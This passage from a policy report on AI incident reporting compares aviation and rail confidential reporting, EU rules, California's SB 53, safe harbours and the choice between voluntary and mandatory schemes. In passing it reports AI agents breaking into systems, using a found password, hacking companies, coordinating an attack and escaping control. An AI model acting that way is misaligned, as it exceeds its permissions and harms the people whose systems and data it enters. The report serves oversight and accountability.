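- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The pilot proves the last condition with the stamped strip.

NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Some pilots probably file to protect themselves, since a pilot who has broken a rule has a good reason to report it.

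NASA does not verify the reports it receives, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it can't order anyone to fix problems. It has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. But the FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, a record that is hard for a new scheme to match.

### Why most railways stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway safety regulator, copied the idea with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which it began testing in 2007 and launched fully in 2014. NASA now receives these reports too. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that only 23 of nearly 800 railways had joined by August 2022 (*Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System*, 2022). The members included Amtrak and several big commuter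 railways, so together they employed about 23% of eligible workers, but none of the largest freight railways, known as Class I, had joined.

A pilot can write to ASRS without her airline's permission, and the government promises not to punish her. A railway worker can use C3RS only if the railway has signed an agreement with the FRA, usually together with the unions, in which the railway promises not to discipline staff for the close calls they report.

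The auditors asked 14 non-members why they had stayed out:

- Ten, including all seven Class I railways of the time, already had their own reporting systems.
- Six were worried about the limits on discipline, mainly because staff might report a mistake just to escape punishment.
- Five thought the reports would arrive too late. NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a report, to make the reporter harder to identify, although it can warn a railway of an urgent hazard within about five days.
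- Five doubted that reports would stay confidential. One small railway had so few staff and incidents that colleagues could guess who had written a report.

Workers at member railways also had doubts. Some did not answer NASA's calls, and one report read, in full, "I was speeding." The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes similar wariness at a large freight railway. The trial was due to run for 12 months, and the railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so staff had little reason to think the protection would last. According to the evaluation, trust grows when workers see that colleagues who report are not punished and that the railway fixes reported problems.

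Railways seem to have become safer after joining C3RS. CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment* cites an FRA analysis in which accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at member railways after they joined, and by 3% elsewhere. Railways that volunteer may already care more about safety, so we can't attribute the whole difference to C3RS.

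The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 members on 24 August 2026, up from 18 in 2022 by the same count. The 2022 figure of 23 counted six small railways under one owner separately. Norfolk Southern, which is still running a pilot, is the only Class I railway on the list. BNSF Railway announced a one-year pilot for about 650 dispatchers in 2024 but is no longer listed. Kelley (2025) reported that no Class I freight railway had ever continued past a pilot.

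The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has since made membership easier. Under its *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), member railways no longer need a waiver to let drivers and conductors who report a close call keep their certification. This saves paperwork, but it doesn't address the large railways' objection to giving up discipline. In March 2025 the FRA disbanded the group that was negotiating with them. A bill introduced in February 2026 would require the large railways to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

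### A duty to report, with protection

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied to aviation since November 2015, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other listed staff to report certain safety events within 72 hours. They usually report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Staff may also report anything else they consider a hazard.

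In return, the employer may not penalise staff based on what they reported. The state must not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that it knows about only from a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or cases where someone plainly disregarded an obvious risk and fell far short of professional standards. The regulation calls this arrangement "just culture".

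National criminal law takes priority over the state's promise of protection, so a pilot in a country with strict prosecutors may still hesitate to report. But the regulation solves the main problem with C3RS because it binds every airline, including those that would never have volunteered. It also shows that a compulsory system doesn't have to be punitive.

### What protection AI reporters have

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor can't use that law to get a copy, but it does little to limit how the reports are used. Cal OES may pass a report to other state agencies. The act does not stop the attorney general, who enforces it, from using a report against the company that filed it, or a court from ordering the company to give a plaintiff a copy. A candid report might also reveal a further violation, because a large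 developer can be penalised for breaking its own published safety framework. The European Commission can likewise act on the facts in a report.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report concerns, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Cal OES is not on that list, although it runs the channel for incident reports.

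An engineer outside the safety team who sees an AI agent use a password it found would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected law-breaking, but the agent's behaviour may not have broken any law. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026, similarly protects only reports of breaches. ASRS, by contrast, accepts reports of anything that worries a pilot.

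### Safe harbours and the problem of negligence

A safe harbour is a rule that limits how others can use a report against the person or company that made it. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. In one version, developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues want safe harbours for outside researchers who test AI models.

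One objection to protecting those who report is that a careless company could file a report and escape the consequences. According to Vince Verna of the locomotive engineers' union, large freight railways make the same complaint about C3RS, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free" programme. Verna prefers to call it a "don't-shoot-the-messenger program". In a proposed system of frontier AI rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) treats liability for severe harms as the backstop, with "no blanket safe harbor".

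Supporters can reply that a safe harbour may protect the report while leaving the conduct it describes open to legal action. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 takes this approach. Nobody may use a company's report, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court, but plaintiffs can still obtain the company's other records in the usual way.

The reply is weaker for AI than for aviation. If a pilot strays off course, a controller may see it on radar, so the FAA can often act without the pilot's report. An AI regulator may have only the developer's logs. ASRS also protects information derived from a report. If an AI safe harbour copied that rule, a regulator who learned about the hospital agent's password from the vendor's notice might be unable to use the logs as proof, and the rule would then protect the conduct as well as the report.

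An AI safe harbour should therefore be narrower. For the hospital's vendor, it might work like this:

| Item | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The first notice and later updates | Regulators and plaintiffs may not use them as evidence against the vendor |
| Logs, settings and emails | Open to both, even if the notice led investigators to them |
| Fine for an inadvertent failure that harmed nobody | Waived if the vendor reported within 72 hours and has no similar violation in the past five years |
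| A patient's claim for compensation | Unaffected |
| A false report, deleted logs or a deliberate breach | No protection |

Some companies would still not report incidents under this rule, because a regulator who has read the notice knows which logs to ask for. That is a real drawback, but a broader waiver would leave an injured patient without the evidence she needs. Limiting the waiver to incidents without harm also follows aviation practice, where accidents get no protection.

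The FRA's first rail trial of C3RS ran for more than five years, which suggests that a pilot scheme for AI should last much longer than a year. A company's lawyers are unlikely to advise it to report candidly if the protection might end before a lawsuit begins, so the rule should also guarantee that reports filed during the pilot stay protected after it ends.

### Whether AI has what aviation had

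A neutral receiver is the easiest of aviation's conditions to reproduce. In the US, NIST is the closest equivalent to NASA because it does not regulate AI companies. But the federal practices also direct reports to the NSA and CISA. Hoefer writes that the White House put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. Companies are unlikely to see the Pentagon as neutral because it buys AI and has its own uses for information about what models can do. A separate office within NIST could work if the law barred it from passing on names except in cases of crime or serious harm.

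Wei and Heim note that AI companies have almost no unions. In the railways, unions negotiate the protections for those who report and persuade members to trust those protections. Unions can also withdraw from a reporting system. CBS News reported that Amtrak's unions had temporarily left C3RS during a dispute over contracts and discipline when a train killed two track workers in Pennsylvania in 2016. Unions are helpful but not strictly necessary. The FRA points to C3RS agreements that cover non-union staff, and ASRS does not require a union's consent. At an AI company, elected staff representatives could help review reports and tell colleagues whether management had kept its promises.

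The shared interest in safety is weaker in AI than in aviation. Pilots are on board the aircraft they report on, and a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline. AI developers would all suffer if a catastrophe led to a ban, but after a smaller incident a rival may gain customers. Wei and Heim expect competition to discourage voluntary reporting and note that developers have been reluctant to share even technical details of their models. The Frontier Model Forum says the field is still in the early stages of building ways to report and share such information.

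AI engineers also have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so the FAA's offer to waive a penalty would mean little to them. They mostly need protection from their employers, which makes their position closer to the railway workers' than to the pilots'. A voluntary scheme that depends on each employer's consent could easily end up like C3RS. A rule modelled on Regulation 376/2014 would suit them better because it would forbid all developers from punishing staff for reporting an incident.

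Removing names from incident reports will protect less in AI than in aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the US debate, and many incidents are distinctive enough to identify the company. Readers of an anonymised account of 1,200 agents meeting on a message board would know which developer it came from. The receiving body can promise an engineer to keep her name secret, but it should warn her that readers may recognise her employer.

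## Choosing between a voluntary scheme and a legal duty

A safe harbour makes reporting an incident less risky, but a company can still stay quiet unless the law requires a report. Governments therefore have to decide whether reporting should be voluntary or mandatory.

There is evidence on each of the usual claims about voluntary schemes and legal duties, and several are only partly true. People usually argue that a voluntary scheme can start soon, set a low threshold and revise definitions that work badly, but that nobody has to take part. They argue that a statute can compel companies and penalise them, but that it takes years, tends to fix a narrow definition, and makes people careful about what they admit.

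### Speed

Voluntary guidance came first in the United States. NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices on 16 October 2026, three months after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. Three House members from each party had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier developers, on 23 July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

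Bills can also fail. Canada's government proposed a reporting mandate in 2022 as part of a wider AI bill, which died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. That left a voluntary code. Wei and Heim note that companies had committed under the code to retaining information about incidents.

Voluntary schemes can be slow to set up. The confidential system for US railways took seven years to go from its first trial to a full launch, while California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

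A legal duty doesn't always need a new statute. NHTSA issued its binding crash-reporting order under powers that Congress had already given it. The government can also require reporting through contracts. Wei and Heim mention White House memoranda from 2024 that required government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. The next administration replaced those memoranda in 2025, so a duty of this kind may not last.

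### Low thresholds and changing definitions

The federal practices cover near misses and events that harm nobody, which the Californian definition mostly excludes. This fits the usual argument that a legal duty needs a higher reporting threshold than a voluntary scheme. But legislators can set a low threshold for a legal duty, as Europe's drug rules do by requiring companies to report even non-serious side effects.

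Legislatures often don't pass broad reporting duties, because the companies that would have to report lobby against them. Lobbying narrowed California's SB 53, and New York and Illinois then copied the narrower version. The FRONTIER Act suggests that a later legislature can restore some of that scope. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, but requires harm for only one of them, a catastrophic risk that materialises. A developer would have to report the theft of its model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach might well count as a loss of control, although companies could still dispute what that phrase means.

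How easily a definition can change depends much more on who has the power to amend it than on whether reporting is compulsory. NHTSA wrote the definition in its compulsory order and can amend it, but Cal OES uses a definition that the legislature wrote into SB 53, which the agency can't amend.

### What compulsion adds

Voluntary disclosure often worked poorly in 2026. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. However, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications although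 no statute required it to.

Other industries have more experience than AI with the choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting. Dixon and Frase observe that in cybersecurity, the US government moved from standards and other soft law to a series of reporting mandates in selected areas.

Europe's wider duty to report side effects is better evidence for mandates than the US drug regulator's MedWatch database, which people sometimes cite. Reports rose steeply where the European duty applied and hardly at all elsewhere. Manufacturers, which must report by law, submit an estimated 90% of MedWatch reports, while most doctors and patients can choose whether to file. But that is a share of the reports received, and it could be just as high if companies reported one incident in twenty and doctors reported almost none. Many manufacturers' reports also begin with a complaint from a doctor or patient,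 so the figure partly reflects people's habit of telling the seller.

More reports are worth having only if something improves as a result. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, the legal scholar Aniket Kesari tested whether such laws reduce identity theft. US states passed them in different years and on different terms. Using complaints in a Federal Trade Commission database, Kesari compared identity theft in each state that adopted a given provision with identity theft in a weighted mix of states without it. Kesari chose the weights so that complaints in the mix had followed the same path as the state's before the change.

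Where firms had to notify a state regulator, usually the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. A basic duty to tell customers and a right for customers to sue each had little effect. This is probably because firms spend more on security when they know an official will read about their failures.

Kesari's study counted complaints rather than thefts, and a state that starts requiring notice to its attorney general may tighten other rules at the same time. It also compared legal duties only with each other, not with a voluntary scheme. So the result supports sending compulsory reports to a regulator, but it does not show how much worse a well-run voluntary scheme would do.

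Kesari's most surprising finding is that laws without an exclusion for low-risk breaches were followed by about 4% more complaints. Perhaps people who receive many notices about trivial breaches stop reading them. If so, the finding applies to public notices, and the threshold for reporting to an agency with staff to sort the reports can be lower than the threshold for notifying every customer.

### Whether a duty makes people defensive

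Car manufacturers gave the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, evasive answers about defects, which suggests that a legal duty to report can make companies less open. But British organisations reacted to the GDPR by reporting breaches they did not need to report.

Fining companies for failing to report encourages them to file, perhaps too much, while fining them for what a report reveals encourages them to say as little as possible. A law can penalize failure to report and restrict penalties for what reports reveal. The EU's aviation regulation, for example, requires pilots to report and forbids their employers to punish them for it.

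A voluntary report is not necessarily candid. OpenAI chose to email Services Australia, but it described a break-in by its own model as a "security vulnerability". Hoefer describes the risk that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. That risk exists under both voluntary and mandatory schemes, and a voluntary report may have less legal protection because no statute covers it.

### What the US government can require today

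The federal government has issued several instruments since September 2026, and none of them gives an AI developer a clear legal duty to report.

| Instrument | What it asks for | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September | Signatories accept four layers of controls and audits | A pledge |
| Task force's demand for disclosure, October | Developers disclose incidents immediately | No statutory authority and no stated penalty |
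| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, October | Developers share control incidents and near misses with the agencies | Voluntary |
| Task force's reporting process | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | In design |
| White House memo, 7 December | Agencies encourage companies to report cyber threats | Addressed to agencies, not companies |

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. Its leaders nonetheless warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should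 handle AI. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the reporting process, is also working on national standards for developers' reports. According to The Express Tribune, he described progress on both to the task force on 12 November but gave no date for either.

Reporting may not be fully voluntary when the government threatens companies that refuse. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use executive powers, including export controls, against companies that don't cooperate. A developer with foreign customers has good reason to take that seriously. Such pressure may produce reports sooner than Congress can, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. A company can't look up which events it must report or by when, and it can't appeal to a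 definition if an official decides that it reported too late. Officials could also be harder on a company they dislike.

According to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, the December memo instead directs agencies to spend a year encouraging companies to share incidents they have no obligation to disclose, and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the flaws they report. The plan follows the task force's recommendation that agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that recommendation from a newsletter by the think tank CSIS.

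The memo concerns cyber threats that companies face. It clearly suits a company in Hugging Face's position, whose systems an agent attacked. It is much less clear that the memo would help OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. The options the task force discussed in November were for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

An agency may agree in a memo to waive its own fines, but it can't stop a customer from suing or a court from ordering the company to hand over the report. A voluntary scheme that promises protection from lawsuits therefore needs a statute from Congress. Businesses have had some protection of that kind for cyber threat data under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but accounts of its current status conflict. Stan writes that the protections lapsed in January 2026, while the Reuters story from November gives December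 as the law's expiry date.

### State laws and a possible federal one

The FRONTIER Act would replace the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post about the July version, calls it "a bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal one that might not survive review. According to the post, developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in an earlier federal bill, and the public could also submit confidential reports.

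One federal duty would be simpler for developers than three state ones. It would also cover more events, and a single federal official would see them all. But the bill contains no protection for whistleblowers, as the post points out, so a developer could fire an employee for using the new channel. If the federal law also displaced SB 53's ban on retaliation, safety staff in California would have less protection than they do now.

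The FRONTIER Act may well change. After the Hugging Face breach, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add provisions on containing models (Kelley, 2026).

California avoids duplicate duties more gently. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard, and then does, has complied with the state's. Congress could adopt a similar arrangement from the federal side, letting state duties lapse only once the federal office is receiving reports and has shown that it can handle them. Otherwise, developers could have no working office to report to for months while a new official hires staff and builds a channel.

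### Australia's turn towards legislation

Australia has used a voluntary approach for longer. In September 2024 its government published a voluntary AI safety standard and proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government set those guardrails aside and relied mainly on existing laws.

Information Age reports that the Medicare breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The contents of that legislation are still undecided. The earlier guardrails might not have helped, because they concerned high-risk uses of AI and the model that broke into the portal was an experiment inside a foreign company. To cover similar cases, an Australian law would have to apply to models that a developer tests abroad and never sells in Australia. It would be difficult to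 enforce unless the developer has staff, customers or contracts in the country.

### Designs that combine the two

#### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

Dixon and Frase propose that a country run three kinds of reporting together. Companies would have to report certain events, individuals and groups could report anything outside that duty under clear guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own easily accessible route. A central authority would set minimum requirements for all three, so that health and transport agencies, for example, record the same basic facts. Each agency would then add fields for its own subject. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

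In the hospital case, the vendor would have no legal duty to report because nobody was hurt. The nurse could file a voluntary report about the lost allergy, and the patient could file a citizen report if she learned about it. If both reports used the same fields, an analyst could match them by date, hospital and product. Information about the password would still be missing unless the vendor also chose to report.

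The argument for this mix is based on case studies of health care, transport and cybersecurity, which each relied mostly on one or two of the three kinds and had gaps as a result. That supports having all three, though nobody has tested the combination on AI. Wei and Heim give an example of how a mix of sources can work in practice, a US directory of dam failures and other incidents that draws on several federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. They think AI databases lack this kind of support from industry and government.

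#### A statute with an adjustable threshold

A legislature can put the duty to report in a statute and let an agency define by rule some or all of the events that trigger it. The agency can then add a new kind of incident within months, while the penalty for failing to report stays the same.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and make rules, but the sponsor's summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The bill itself lists the four kinds of incident, so the Under Secretary could probably clarify what "loss of control" means but not add a fifth kind.

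An agency with the flexibility to lower a reporting threshold can also raise it. A new government might quietly remove most of the triggers, or companies might persuade the agency to do so. A statute can limit this risk by fixing a minimum list of triggers, such as deaths, theft of model weights and break-ins by an AI agent, which the agency may extend but not shorten. For urgent cases, the statute could let the agency issue a temporary rule that expires after six months unless the agency has consulted the public and confirmed it.

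#### A voluntary tier below the legal one

The legal duty can also stay narrow if a voluntary scheme covers events below its threshold. This is how levels 2 and 3 of the monitoring ladder fit together. In the US, an amended text of H.R. 9333 from the House Science Committee (2026) could support the voluntary tier. It would have NIST run a programme, with advice from CISA, for the voluntary reporting and tracking of AI "flaws". Flaws are closer to hazards than to incidents, so NIST would have to interpret the term broadly to include near misses.

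A voluntary report should not discharge a legal duty to report. Otherwise, a company could send a serious incident to the voluntary scheme and later claim that it had told the government. But when it is unclear which tier applies, a voluntary report could protect the company from a penalty for lateness while lawyers work that out, provided that the company files any legally required report within a few days of their answer.

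The two tiers should probably have separate staff, because the lower one is for learning and the upper one is partly for accountability.

### One incident, four reports

New AI laws apply to companies that already report data breaches, cyberattacks and financial disruptions. Suppose a bank in the EU runs an AI agent on a cloud company's servers. On Monday at 9:00, the bank and the cloud company notice that the agent has published customer records and brought down the payment system. The bank classifies this as a major incident at 13:00.

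| Law | Who reports | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial rules (Digital Operational Resilience Act) | The bank | Its financial supervisor | Monday, 17:00 |
| Cybersecurity law (NIS2) | The cloud company, if the incident is significant for its service | The national cyber authority | Tuesday, 9:00 |
| Data protection law (GDPR) | The bank | The data protection authority | Thursday, 9:00 |
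| AI Act, Article 55 | The model's provider, if this is a serious incident and its model has systemic risk | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" |

Three companies may have to file four reports, in four formats, while their engineers are trying to stop the agent. Each authority receives only part of the information, and the AI Office may receive nothing, because the model's provider might not have heard about the incident.

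Legislators have two main ways to reduce the duplication. One is to waive or narrow a reporting duty when another law already requires a similar report. EU banks already report under the financial rules instead of NIS2, and Article 73 of the AI Act limits what some providers must report when another EU law requires equivalent reports. Under the US cyber reporting act of 2022, a company need not report to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially the same information in a similar time frame and the two agencies have an agreement. This saves work, but the body that does not receive the report may miss facts it needs, since a financial supervisor, for example, has little reason to ask whether the agent ignored its instructions.

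The other way is to file once and share. The company completes a common first notice, with the same basic fields for everyone, and answers a few extra questions:

- Does the incident involve personal data?
- Has it interrupted a service that other people depend on?
- Did an AI agent get past a limit or act without instructions?
- Who supplied the model?

A "yes" or "don't know" sends the notice to the relevant authority. The AI Office learns from the last answer whom to contact, so it no longer depends on the provider finding out by chance. In the example, one notice from the bank by 17:00 on Monday would meet both its deadlines. The cloud company and the model's provider could then add their own accounts under the same case number. Each authority would ask for further details later, on its own form.

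The European Commission proposed a single entry point of this kind in November 2025, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. One filing could satisfy several cyber, financial and data protection reporting duties, but not those under the AI Act. In the US, the White House task force has called for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication, according to Newsroom America.

Adding AI reports to a system that sends one filing to several authorities is mostly simple, with two exceptions. First, an authority can't waive a deadline set by a law it doesn't administer, so legislators have to state that one filing meets the requirements of every law involved. Second, sharing can break a promise made to companies that report voluntarily. If a voluntary report about a near miss goes automatically to an agency that can fine the company, the company will stop sending such reports. The form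 should therefore show which bodies will receive a report before the company submits it, and any limits on how they may use it should apply to every copy.

### Does a voluntary tier delay legislation?

Critics can make a good case that voluntary schemes delay legislation. A government under pressure wants to show that it has acted, and a voluntary scheme lets it do so without a political fight. After the US accord, which Trump called "morally binding", the task force's opening meeting discussed no new rules. Australia chose to rely on existing laws and had no dedicated AI statute when an agent entered one of its government's websites. Companies can also ask legislators to wait until the scheme has had time to work. And if few reports arrive, somebody will take the low number as proof that incidents are rare.

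Supporters of a voluntary scheme can reply that legislators who act without reports write bad definitions. California drew up its four categories before anyone had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack, and none of them covered it. NHTSA could narrow its crash order sensibly because its staff had read thousands of reports. A voluntary scheme gives legislators cases to test their wording on. It also trains the staff who will receive the compulsory reports, and it collects reports while a bill is pending, which matters because the bill may fail, as Canada's did.

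The events of 2026 support the second case in one respect, because public disclosure seems to have hurried legislators along. After companies and researchers made incidents public, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act asked for stronger provisions, California's governor ordered new safety rules, and Australia moved towards a statute. But legislators can't act on confidential reports that stay in an agency's files, so a voluntary scheme that publishes nothing could easily have the effect that critics fear.

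Much of the disagreement goes away if the voluntary scheme has an end date and the government starts drafting a bill when the scheme begins. The scheme should publish anonymised cases every few months, along with the names of the developers that have joined. At the end date, the legislature should have to vote on whether to replace the scheme, keep it or add a legal duty to it. Companies could still lobby for an extension, but they would have to do so in public, after the cases had been published.

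### A procedure for a government without an AI statute

1. **Open a channel now.** Set up the minimum intake, and publish a short list of events to report, such as an agent that enters someone else's system without permission. Promise in writing how officials will and won't use the reports. This should take weeks.
2. **Look for existing powers.** Ask the product safety, cyber, data protection and financial regulators whether they can already order companies to report AI incidents. If one can, have it issue an order for deaths, serious injuries and break-ins. Put the same duty in every government contract for AI.
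3. **Start drafting a statute for what those powers can't reach.** Incidents inside a developer's own laboratory will probably be the main gap. Write a minimum list of triggers that doesn't depend on injury, and let an agency add to it by rule. Protect employees who report, and let one filing satisfy overlapping laws.
4. **Check the voluntary scheme after six months.** Compare its reports with the incidents that journalists, victims and researchers found. Ask developers to let an auditor search a sample of their transcripts, and count a refusal as evidence too.
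5. **Decide how much to compel.** If every major developer has joined and reported listed events within days, the statute can stay close to its minimum list. If a developer has stayed out, or knew about a listed event and kept quiet, move that kind of event into the statute at once.
6. **Keep the voluntary tier after the statute takes effect.** Use it for near misses and for events that nobody has thought to list, and review once a year which of them now belong in the law.
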